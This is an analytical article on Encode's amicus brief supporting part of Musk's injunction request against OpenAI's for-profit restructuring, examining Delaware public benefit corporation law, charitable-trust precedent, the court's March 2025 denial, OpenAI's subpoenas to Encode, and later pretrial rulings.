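# Encode's amicus brief against OpenAI's for-profit conversion in Musk v. OpenAI

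## OpenAI's restructuring plan and the lawsuit against it

On 27 December 2024 Encode, a youth-led group that works on AI policy, asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to accept an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to a case). The brief supported part of Elon Musk's request to halt the restructuring of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, backed the filing in a press release that Encode (2024) issued two days later. Hinton had won a Nobel Prize that autumn, and the press focused on him. Gizmodo's *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI* mentions Encode only in the line under the headline.

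### A charity with a company under it

OpenAI began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Sam Altman, Musk and several others founded it as a research lab. It had no products or revenue, and its founders believed that progress would depend more on the ideas of top researchers than on huge computers. According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and cloud companies contributed computing credits. OpenAI's stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

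In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) compares OpenAI's charitable status to a contract with California and Delaware. In this comparison, OpenAI got tax exemption and the other benefits of a charity, and in return it had to stick to its mission. The attorneys general of those two states oversee the arrangement.

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that better AI would keep needing more computing power, and it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost around $10 billion. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donations would not cover that cost, so OpenAI set up a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit and sold stakes in it. Under this capped-profit structure, investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and any surplus would go to the nonprofit.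 The company raised over $100 million in its first round, and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

The mission's priority over profit and the nonprofit's control of the company both matter to the later dispute. The company's operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", and investors took their stakes on those terms. The nonprofit's board sat at the top of a chain of companies and could overrule everyone below it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. Musk's lawyers later said that Microsoft had forced the board to reverse its decision. Whoever was responsible, the episode weakens the case for relying on nonprofit control as a safeguard, since the board had the legal authority to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out.

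### What OpenAI proposed in December 2024

Altman told staff in September 2024 that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year. In *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, Hays (2024) reported the first public confirmation, which came in a blog post that December. The post is dated 27 December, but Encode's brief gives its date as the 26th.

OpenAI planned to turn its existing for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, and its stated public benefit would be OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers would set. The PBC would "run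 and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff to pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

People objected to the plan because OpenAI's charity would have lost its power over the company building the technology. The plan's usual name, "for-profit conversion", is slightly imprecise, because the charity would have remained a charity, and a very rich one.

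OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was that it needed more money. It had just raised $6.6 billion, which Hays describes as the largest venture capital round in history, but it said it needed more than it had imagined. Rivals were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The old terms were unusual because they capped investors' returns and gave them no share in the proceeds of AGI if OpenAI built it. OpenAI also said that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and did not let the nonprofit easily "do more than control the for-profit", although that control was arguably the nonprofit's most important job.

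Nobody seriously disputed that frontier AI costs more than donors will give. But the need for capital explains the plan to end the profit cap much better than the plan to end nonprofit control, because a company can sell ordinary, uncapped shares while a charity keeps the power to appoint its directors. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. Investors in late 2024 may have wanted nonprofit control to end too, but OpenAI did not explicitly make that case in its December post.

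Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, saw "red flags" in the proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He pointed out that OpenAI had not explained who would hold the voting rights. He also worried that a well-funded but separate nonprofit would make it easier for the PBC to gradually become a "normal company", when the original mission had to guide everyday decisions about pricing and safety measures.

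### Musk's case and the four requests

Musk had been in court over OpenAI's direction for most of a year when it published its plan. He had left OpenAI in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. He filed the federal case, No. 4:24-cv-04722, on 5 August 2024. It is before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and is known as both *Musk v. Altman* and *Musk v. OpenAI*.

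Musk expanded the case on 14 November with an amended complaint containing 26 claims. It added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI employee, as plaintiffs, and Microsoft, the investor Reid Hoffman and the Microsoft employee Deannah Templeton as defendants. It also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because he had not responded when the plaintiffs tried to get him to join their side.

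The lawsuit's central claim concerned a charitable trust, which is property given for a charitable purpose that its holders must use for that purpose. Musk had donated more than $44 million. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk and Zilis (2024) argued that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. They cited a September 2017 email in which Musk told Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. By Musk's account they did commit, and he then gave at least $10.3 million more.

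Musk's lawyers filed that motion on 29 November 2024. A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops a party from acting until the case is decided, and they wanted one that would bar the defendants from four things:

1. Making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had imposed such a condition in its October 2024 funding round, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.
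2. Sharing directors with Microsoft, or benefiting from sensitive information that had passed between the two boards. Hoffman had sat on both, and Templeton had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's. The legal basis was the Clayton Act, which forbids competitors to have directors in common.
3. Furthering the conversion of OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets. This rested on the charitable trust claim, and **it is the only one of the four that Encode supported**.
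4. Causing OpenAI, Inc. to do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Here the plaintiffs relied on California's law against self-dealing by the directors of charities.

Encode specified in the title of its filing that it supports only "the part of" the motion aimed at the restructuring. This is probably because the first two requests are largely the grievances of a business rival, and OpenAI was already calling the motion an "evidence-free effort to harass a competitor". Musk's lawyers did try to tie the antitrust claims to safety, arguing that OpenAI would feel less pressure to make its own products safe if it deprived safety-minded start-ups of capital, but Encode did not take up that argument.

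Under the December plan, OpenAI, Inc. would not itself have become a for-profit enterprise, so a judge could have read the first half of the third request as not applying to the plan. The second half, about transferring material assets, fits the plan better, particularly if control over the company counts as an asset of the charity, as Encode would argue.

Musk had organised xAI as a public benefit corporation (PBC), the same form OpenAI now wanted. This makes him an odd advocate for nonprofit control, but it damages his claim less than it may seem to. His complaint was about what had become of gifts to a charity, and one can object to that while thinking PBCs respectable.

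### What the judge had to weigh

Judges grant preliminary injunctions sparingly, since the plaintiff is asking for relief before a trial and on a thin record. Gonzalez Rogers laid out the rules in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Under the Supreme Court's test, from a 2008 case called *Winter*, the plaintiff must establish all of the following:

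- The plaintiff will probably win the case on the merits.
- Without the injunction, the plaintiff will probably suffer irreparable harm, the kind that a later judgment cannot undo.
- The balance of equities favours the plaintiff: roughly, it would be fairer to restrain the defendant than to leave the plaintiff exposed.
- The injunction is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the court in Oakland, allows a second route, a sliding scale on which a strong showing on one element can make up for a weaker showing on another. A plaintiff whose chance of winning looks no better than even fails the first item above, but can still get an injunction by raising "serious questions" about the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favour. Irreparable injury must still be likely, and the injunction must still serve the public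 interest. A plaintiff with neither a fair chance of winning nor questions serious enough to need litigating loses, however strong the showing on the other elements. Musk's lawyers said they could meet either standard.

The test limited what Encode could hope to achieve. Under both routes, Musk had to show that the public interest favored him, but that alone was not enough. Encode wrote about the public interest and had nothing to add on whether a handful of emails between Musk and Altman had created a charitable trust, so a judge could have agreed with the whole brief and still denied Musk's request.

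### What an amicus can do, and who this one was

An amicus needs the judge's permission, which judges have wide discretion to grant or refuse. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) cites an earlier case in which Gonzalez Rogers herself had allowed outside groups to participate, and describes the "classic role" of an amicus as helping the court in a case of general public interest. The plaintiffs consented to the filing, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Templeton and Hoffman did not. Encode also declared that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its counsel had paid for it.

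If the judge accepts an amicus brief, it becomes part of the court record and she may consider its arguments, as Fortune (2025) explained when former OpenAI employees asked to file one a few months after Encode. She does not have to respond to those arguments. An amicus cannot add claims to the case, call witnesses or appeal the decision, so Encode's only input was its seven-page brief.

Encode, the group that filed the brief, is younger than OpenAI. Sneha Revanur started it in July 2020, when she was 15, to campaign against a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of algorithms in the state's justice system. The group's concerns changed as the technology did. Revanur told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that she had at first thought the danger was people trusting AI that was not good enough, but that using ChatGPT in her first year at college persuaded her she had badly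 underestimated what was coming.

By late 2024 Encode's best-known work was on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to take extra precautions against catastrophic risks. Encode was a co-sponsor, California's term for an outside organisation that helps to negotiate a bill's text. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, a few months before the OpenAI filing.

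Encode told the court that it had over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. In October 2025 it had only three full-time employees, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), and Revanur, still a student, was not one of them. Encode has said that Musk does not fund it.

Encode used its volunteers to explain why a judge should listen to it. It called itself "uniquely qualified as a voice representing the public interest" because it spoke for a movement of young people who would inherit the world OpenAI was building. Revanur has since become more careful about such claims. She told 80,000 Hours that it had been hard to turn a network of unpaid school and college students into political results, and that it is "almost impossible" for her to present herself as the voice of the people on AI, because people's views are so varied and often half-formed.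 She added that this had been just as true under Encode's old set-up. A court does not require an amicus to represent anyone, so the boast probably did Encode no harm, but the brief has to be judged on its arguments rather than on the number of people behind it.

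## What the brief argued and who backed it

Encode's lawyers had no inside knowledge of OpenAI, so they relied mostly on public statements by OpenAI and Altman. They argued that the public has an interest in AI being safe, that the restructuring would undermine OpenAI's commitment to safety, and that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control over AGI. They concluded in a single sentence that an injunction "is in the public interest", the only part of the four-part test they addressed. Gonzalez Rogers later treated that part as "derivative of, and dependent on" the merits of Musk's claim, in a passage that *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* quotes.

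### AI safety as a public interest

In the Ninth Circuit, the public interest becomes relevant when an injunction could affect people beyond the parties. To show that this injunction could, Encode began with a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had signed the statement, as had "recent winners of Nobel Prizes for their work on AI", a phrase that includes Hinton but doesn't name him. Encode also cited present-day problems such as algorithmic bias, disinformation and lost jobs, which a judge might find less speculative than extinction.

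Encode also cited polls. In a Pew survey from late 2023, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The institute was launching as an advocacy group when it released the poll, so its figure deserves a little more caution than Pew's.

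OpenAI had little reason to contest any of this. But the rest of the brief depends on the idea that a charity should control AI, and someone can worry about AI without believing that.

### A duty to the mission or a duty to balance

Encode's main legal argument was that OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate" if it became a PBC, because a PBC's directors only have to balance the public benefit against other interests. Encode relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, for the rule that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". OpenAI's own Charter went further, stating that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

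This contrast is real, but *Oberly* helps Encode less than the quotation suggests. The case began after Fred Kirby replaced his siblings on the board of the family foundation with his wife and children. The judges applied the special duty and still ruled for Kirby. Just before the sentence Encode quoted, they wrote that a court cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's "facially valid decisions", any more than it can those of a business. OpenAI's board could have argued that trading control for an enormous endowment was one of those decisions. Encode left out the sentence after the quotation, which would have helped it more because the judges said there that a charity has no power to take an action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals.

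Encode also treated the nonprofit's duty as one of ensuring safety, which is not quite right. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring, quotes the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. A board could sincerely believe that moving fast serves that purpose, and a judge following *Oberly* would be reluctant to disagree.

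Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests. Encode left out one of them, the interests of the people the company affects, which for a company building AGI could mean nearly everyone. Encode was right that directors owe no duty to members of the public under section 365(b), but its quotation from that subsection stops just before a safe harbour for directors. They satisfy their duties if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A judge applying this test would be unlikely to rule against a board for putting profit ahead of safety, or safety ahead of profit.

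A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, in a case about a financing deal that would take investors from about 25% of a PBC to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors must instead balance all three interests, applied the safe harbour and dismissed the claims. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that represented OpenAI against Musk, interpreted the ruling the same way. Encode could not have known about this ruling, but it weakens the brief's description of a PBC as "required to seek a return for investors", at least if that means putting returns first.

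Encode's claim that the new company would have "no enforceable commitment to safety" is also too strong. Under section 367, which the brief does not discuss, shareholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

In practice this would not have been much of a safeguard. OpenAI reported a value of $300 billion in spring 2025, according to Newsday, so a 2% stake would have been worth $6 billion, and shareholders with that much invested rarely sue a company for putting too much emphasis on profit. The nonprofit might have been an exception, since it would presumably have held more than 2% under the December plan. But it would have had to get past the safe harbour in court, whereas under the existing structure it could overrule the company. A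 stock market listing would make more difference, because shareholders could then sue with $2 million in shares, which a campaign group could plausibly raise.

The public could not easily enforce the old duty either. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the court in *Oberly v. Kirby* said that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal in effect ratifies it for them. So the restructuring would have moved the policing of OpenAI's central decisions from public officials to investors. Encode did not make this argument, which supports its side better than the argument that the duty would disappear.

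### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI's Charter covers the case where another developer is about to reach AGI ahead of it. If that developer's project is "value-aligned" and careful about safety, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Encode said OpenAI had not explained how a for-profit company could legally do that for a competitor.

As Cook later read the law, the directors of a public benefit corporation could probably give up the business to help a rival if they were well informed, had no personal stake and thought the public benefit required it. Shareholders might argue that no sensible person would approve that, and no court has ruled on such a case. The larger problem is that nobody could easily force the directors to do it.

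Probably no one could have made the nonprofit do it. When Encode asked for permission to file, it told the judge that OpenAI had made "binding commitments to the public". In the brief itself, its lawyers wrote more cautiously that the clause "reinforces" the charitable mission. *Oberly* suggests that they were right to be cautious. In that case, Kirby's siblings relied on a 1966 letter in which their father hoped the family would go on managing the foundation. The judges gave the letter no legal weight because the father could have put his wish into the foundation's governing documents and had not. They said, however, that the letter might have helped to resolve an ambiguity in the certificate of incorporation.

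OpenAI's Charter probably never bound the company by itself, but a judge might have used it to work out what benefiting humanity requires. Its commitment to stop competing with and assist a "value-aligned" project that is close to building AGI first also lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is value-aligned, and a company competing with that rival has a strong incentive to delay that decision.

Former employees disagree about how much the Charter was worth. Anish Tondwalkar, an engineer who left in 2024, called the clause an important assurance and warned that OpenAI's safeguards could "vanish overnight", Newsday reported. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Todor Markov, a researcher who moved to Anthropic, had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" that provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. Both men opposed the restructuring,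 but if Markov is right, losing the Charter would remove little protection.

### The power to cancel all equity

The brief takes its other specific safeguard from an October 2022 text message, in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode wrote that "it goes without saying" that the nonprofit could not do this after the restructuring. OpenAI published the message in December 2024, in a post meant to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit.

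That is probably correct, since the plan was to give investors ordinary shares, which a board cannot simply declare void. But Encode cited only Altman's description of the power, not a clause in any OpenAI agreement that created it. Using the power would also have been very hard. Investors had put over $60 billion into the company by April 2025, according to Booth's *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*. The board could not keep Altman out after firing him in 2023, and wiping out every investor would have met far more resistance. The threat may still have been useful, because investors who know they could lose everything have a reason to take the board's safety concerns seriously.

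Altman wrote in the same message that he had seen no other way to raise enough money and still "give the AGI to humanity". Encode asked who would get the AGI if OpenAI abandoned that structure, a fair question that OpenAI's December post about shares and endowments had not really answered.

### Whether control of AGI can have a price

Encode then argued that control over AGI is one of the nonprofit's charitable assets, and that the nonprofit should not sell it at any price. It cited OpenAI's warning to investors that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and Altman's remark that AGI would "get built exactly once". If OpenAI believed this, Encode argued, no sum could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, which the brief called "priceless".

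It is reasonable to call control an asset, and the *Oberly* judges noted that a block of shares large enough to control a company sells at a premium. But a premium implies a price, and the judges let the Kirby foundation sell a large block of stock to a company with close ties to its directors because the price was fair. Encode cited no case or statute in this part of the brief. As written, "priceless" is a moral argument, and it works only for someone who takes OpenAI's forecasts as seriously as Encode did. If AGI is mostly a sales pitch, financial advisers can value control of OpenAI much as they would control of any other company.

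Encode could have made a legal argument without claiming that the price was infinite. The Kirby foundation existed to hold investments and give away the proceeds, so exchanging one set of investments for another did not affect its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. On this view, an endowment for health care and education would be a poor substitute for control over the company building AGI, almost regardless of the endowment's size.

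Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was a lead author of Not For Private Gain, an April 2025 letter to the attorneys general that developed this argument. Its signatories called the loss of control a breach of fiduciary duty, as NBC DFW reported, and argued that the restructuring should not go ahead no matter how much the nonprofit received.

Other critics of OpenAI were willing to discuss money. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, more than 50 leaders of California nonprofits asked the state's attorney general to make sure the charity got adequate compensation. Musk, the plaintiff whose motion Encode supported, had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including the one Encode called "priceless". He was probably trying to raise the price or disrupt the deal.

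### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to this criticism in April 2025, after former employees had also made it in their own brief and letter. It told Goldman that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic and xAI. In a statement to Booth, it added that those companies "do not support a nonprofit" and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

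The first point misses Encode's complaint, which was about control of the company. The comparison with Anthropic is harder to dismiss. If a PBC cannot be trusted with AGI, people who left OpenAI over safety should be uneasy about working for one. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Booth that he would like Anthropic and xAI to be nonprofits too. He compared OpenAI to a conservation charity asking to become a logging company because other logging companies exist. The analogy works well against the idea that OpenAI may break its commitments because its rivals never made them, but it does not show that the public would be safer if OpenAI kept them and fell behind.

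Encode did not consider how an injunction might harm the public, for instance if OpenAI lost funding and a less careful company took its place. This is a serious gap in a brief about the public interest. Booth reported that investors in OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025 could withdraw half the money if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. Encode may have thought the risk worth taking, but it should have said why.

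### What Hinton and Russell said

Hinton gave a three-sentence statement for the press release that Encode issued on 29 December, but he did not sign the brief, which never names him. His statement did not mention Musk or the lawsuit. SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the ‘godfather of AI’ join Elon Musk’s bid* (2025) therefore overstates his role in its headline, as Gizmodo did.

Hinton said that OpenAI had made safety commitments in its Charter and received "numerous tax and other benefits" as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a bad message to others in the field. The point about tax benefits was his own, since Encode's brief cited OpenAI's tax return only for its description of the mission. Hinton had recently told the BBC that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years, but his objection to the restructuring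 does not depend on that estimate and would apply equally to a charity that ran hospitals.

In the same press release, Russell said the nonprofit board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI "exposing humanity to existential risk", and with it "its own reason for existing". He called it "abhorrent" that investors' profit-and-loss calculations alone should decide whether humanity continues to exist. That overstates the role of profit, since Delaware requires PBC directors to balance it against other interests, but his account of what the board would lose is close to the brief's central argument. He later told Booth that the nonprofit's control was an "off-switch" that OpenAI was proposing to disable.

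Encode's own staff made a similar case in the release. Calvin said the public needs an organisation "legally bound to prioritize safety over profits" to control transformative AI. Revanur accused a handful of companies of keeping the profits and leaving everyone else with the consequences, and called on the courts to intervene.

Hinton and Russell signed the April 2025 letter to the attorneys general. According to Newsday, Hinton said then that he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to carry it out "instead of enriching their investors". He also said he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk". That August, he and Russell signed an open letter, announced by Encode (2025), with seven questions for OpenAI about its revised plans, including whether it would stand by its Charter. The August letter seems to be Hinton's most recent public action on OpenAI's structure.

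Russell later testified for Musk as an expert witness at the trial in May 2026, for which he was paid $5,000 an hour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). He warned that the "winner-take-all" contest over AI was itself a threat to humanity. He was Musk's only expert on AI technology, but eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that his testimony did not answer the central legal question. SecurityWeek reported that Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, which left little room for the concern Russell had raised in Encode's press release.

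## What the court did with the brief and the case

Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, although OpenAI and Microsoft had withheld their consent. Microsoft also filed an opposition to Encode, which Law360 lists in the case. The judge's permission to file is probably weak evidence of what she thought of the argument, because the standard for granting it is low. Encode had told her that courts generally show "great liberality" towards amicus briefs.

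The former OpenAI employees who tried to file a similar brief in April 2025 were less successful. Gonzalez Rogers denied their request later that spring, while deciding which of Musk's claims to dismiss. She wrote in a footnote that their brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues".

The former employees' inside knowledge of OpenAI was part of the problem, even though they knew far more about the company than Encode did. Courts get disputed facts from witnesses, who testify under oath and face cross-examination, and an amicus does neither. If Musk wanted the employees' recollections in the case, his lawyers could have asked them for sworn statements. Encode, by contrast, had mostly quoted published documents.

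Timing probably mattered too. Encode filed its brief when the judge had to decide whether an injunction would serve the public. The employees filed theirs when she was deciding whether Musk had stated valid claims, which does not depend on the public interest.

### The order of 4 March 2025

The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four of Musk's requests on 4 March 2025. Three of them failed for reasons that had nothing to do with Encode:

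- **Investors.** xAI relied mainly on three newspaper articles to show that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors, and could not produce a statement from a single investor. Altman denied the allegation in a declaration. xAI had also raised over $11 billion, which made it hard to argue that anyone had starved it of capital.
- **Shared directors.** Hoffman and Templeton had both left their roles at OpenAI before Musk complained about them, so there was no overlap for the judge to stop.
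- **Self-dealing.** California law lets only certain people sue over self-dealing at a charity, including its directors, officers and members. Musk and Zilis were none of these, and the state's attorney general had not given them permission to sue.

The request that Encode supported got much further. Nobody disputed that Musk had given OpenAI more than $44 million, but the parties disagreed about whether his gifts had created a contract or a charitable trust that he could enforce. There was no gift agreement, so Musk had to rely on emails and some later posts on X.

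Some of the emails helped Musk's case. In June 2015 Altman described a plan for OpenAI that included making it a nonprofit, and Musk replied "Agree on all". After Musk's funding threat in September 2017, Altman told him that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Other emails helped very little. In one, Musk congratulated the founders on a great beginning, and in another he complained that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

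OpenAI had argued that there was no evidence it had solicited Musk's money on the terms he described. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and called the emails "highly suggestive". But she did not think they were enough by themselves, partly because other evidence implied that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chance of winning "a toss-up", which is too low for a preliminary injunction.

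She then made the other three parts of the test depend on that answer. If a trust existed, she wrote, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and the balance of equities would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs". The Ninth Circuit's sliding scale did not help Musk, probably because his strong showings all assumed that he was right about the trust.

Gonzalez Rogers used OpenAI's incorporation papers to decide what the public interest required. They state that the charity is "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. They also say that the technology will benefit the public and that OpenAI will seek to open-source it "when applicable". She accepted the plaintiffs' point that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that a transfer to a for-profit put any of this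 at risk.

Encode had reached nearly the same conclusion, but by arguing that unsafe AI endangers the public. It quoted OpenAI's 2017 registration with California, in which OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology". Gonzalez Rogers did not use the registration, and the passages she quoted from the incorporation papers do not mention safety. Her order does not mention Encode or its brief. She may have found the brief useful, since judges often read things they don't cite, but she could have written the public-interest passage without it.

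The judge's reasoning on irreparable harm was closer to what Hinton had said about tax benefits in Encode's press release. At the hearing, she asked Musk's lawyers whether the harm was that people could take a tax deduction for funding a nonprofit, which could then use the money to make a profit. They agreed, and she found that using "the public's money" in this way causes significant and irreparable harm. However, irreparable harm usually means harm that money cannot repair, and a lost tax payment is a monetary loss. She also noted that Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI's assets, made the week after the hearing, "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

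In the order, Gonzalez Rogers did offer Musk a trial on the conversion in the autumn of 2025, citing the public interest and the harm that an unlawful conversion could cause. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028.

### Whether the judge was sending a signal

Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, thought the order was much worse for OpenAI than the headlines suggested. In his view, Gonzalez Rogers was unsure whether Musk had standing (the right to bring this particular claim) but deliberately signaled that the claim could have merit if someone with standing brought it. He pointed out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware unquestionably have standing.

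Rob Wiblin made a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calling standing a slightly boring technical question and saying that the judge seemed very sympathetic to Musk on the substance. His guest Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, agreed that the judge seemed sympathetic. But when Wiblin asked whether the judge had made clear what she found objectionable, Chan Loui said "not really" and added that she could not make sense of part of the discussion of tax benefits.

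Lovely and Wiblin seem to be wrong about standing. OpenAI did challenge Musk's standing, and Gonzalez Rogers addressed this in footnote 11. Older American trust law generally stopped donors from suing to enforce a charitable trust, but newer authorities allow a settlor, the person who put the property into the trust, to do so. She followed what she called "the modern trend", found Musk's standing sufficient "for purposes of this motion", and refused to dismiss the claim on that ground. Her doubt was about whether a trust had ever existed, which depends on what Musk and OpenAI agreed, and she wanted a trial to settle that.

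The sympathetic passages are also weaker than they look because most of them are conditional. A judge can agree that stopping a breach of trust would be in the public interest without believing that anyone has breached one. The sentence about the public's money is the best evidence for Lovely's reading because it has no such condition, but it appears in a discussion that the judge had already made dependent on the trust question. Fortune (2025) quoted a blunter version of the narrow reading, in which a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

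Lovely was on firmer ground about the attorneys general. Musk needed the emails because his claim rested on promises made to him, whereas an attorney general could start from the charity's stated purpose, whatever anyone had told Musk. This applies to Encode's argument too. Encode wrote about the duties that come with running a charity, and those duties would exist if Musk had never given OpenAI a cent. **Its brief would have been more useful to an attorney general than to the plaintiff it was supporting.**

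Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute at UCLA, told Lovely that the order was "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to restructure quickly.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode

By then OpenAI had countersued Musk, accusing him of a "years-long harassment campaign" that included press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets". In August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims, according to Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*. That month OpenAI also served subpoenas, legal demands for evidence, on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin.

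Calvin wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner and demanded private messages, including his exchanges with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53, a California AI safety law that legislators were still debating when the subpoenas arrived. Goldman reported at the time that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

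Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the case on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind it. Encode denied that Musk funded it. But its declaration to the court about who had paid for the brief did not cover the rest of its budget, so Kwon's question about funding was reasonable. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages to legislators. If the aim was to find out whether Musk was paying Encode, records of its donors and its contacts with Musk would have been enough.

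Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Calvin said that Encode had objected to the demand and had not handed over its private communications. He added that a magistrate judge had criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence more generally. That criticism was not a ruling that these subpoenas were improper.

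### The trial and the verdict

Gonzalez Rogers had offered an autumn trial, but in April 2025 she set the trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*).

OpenAI and Microsoft then tried to end the case without a trial, and Gonzalez Rogers ruled against them in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes evidence from Brockman's private notes, including a line about telling Musk that OpenAI was committed to being a nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp, or benefit corporation, is the kind of company OpenAI proposed to become in December 2024. Gonzalez Rogers also found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties, but she rejected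 a claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense.

OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that Musk had sued too late. The judge would not end the case on that ground either, because Musk had offered a timeline that put his claims within the three-year limit for breach of charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal. The jury would have to decide whether to believe that timeline.

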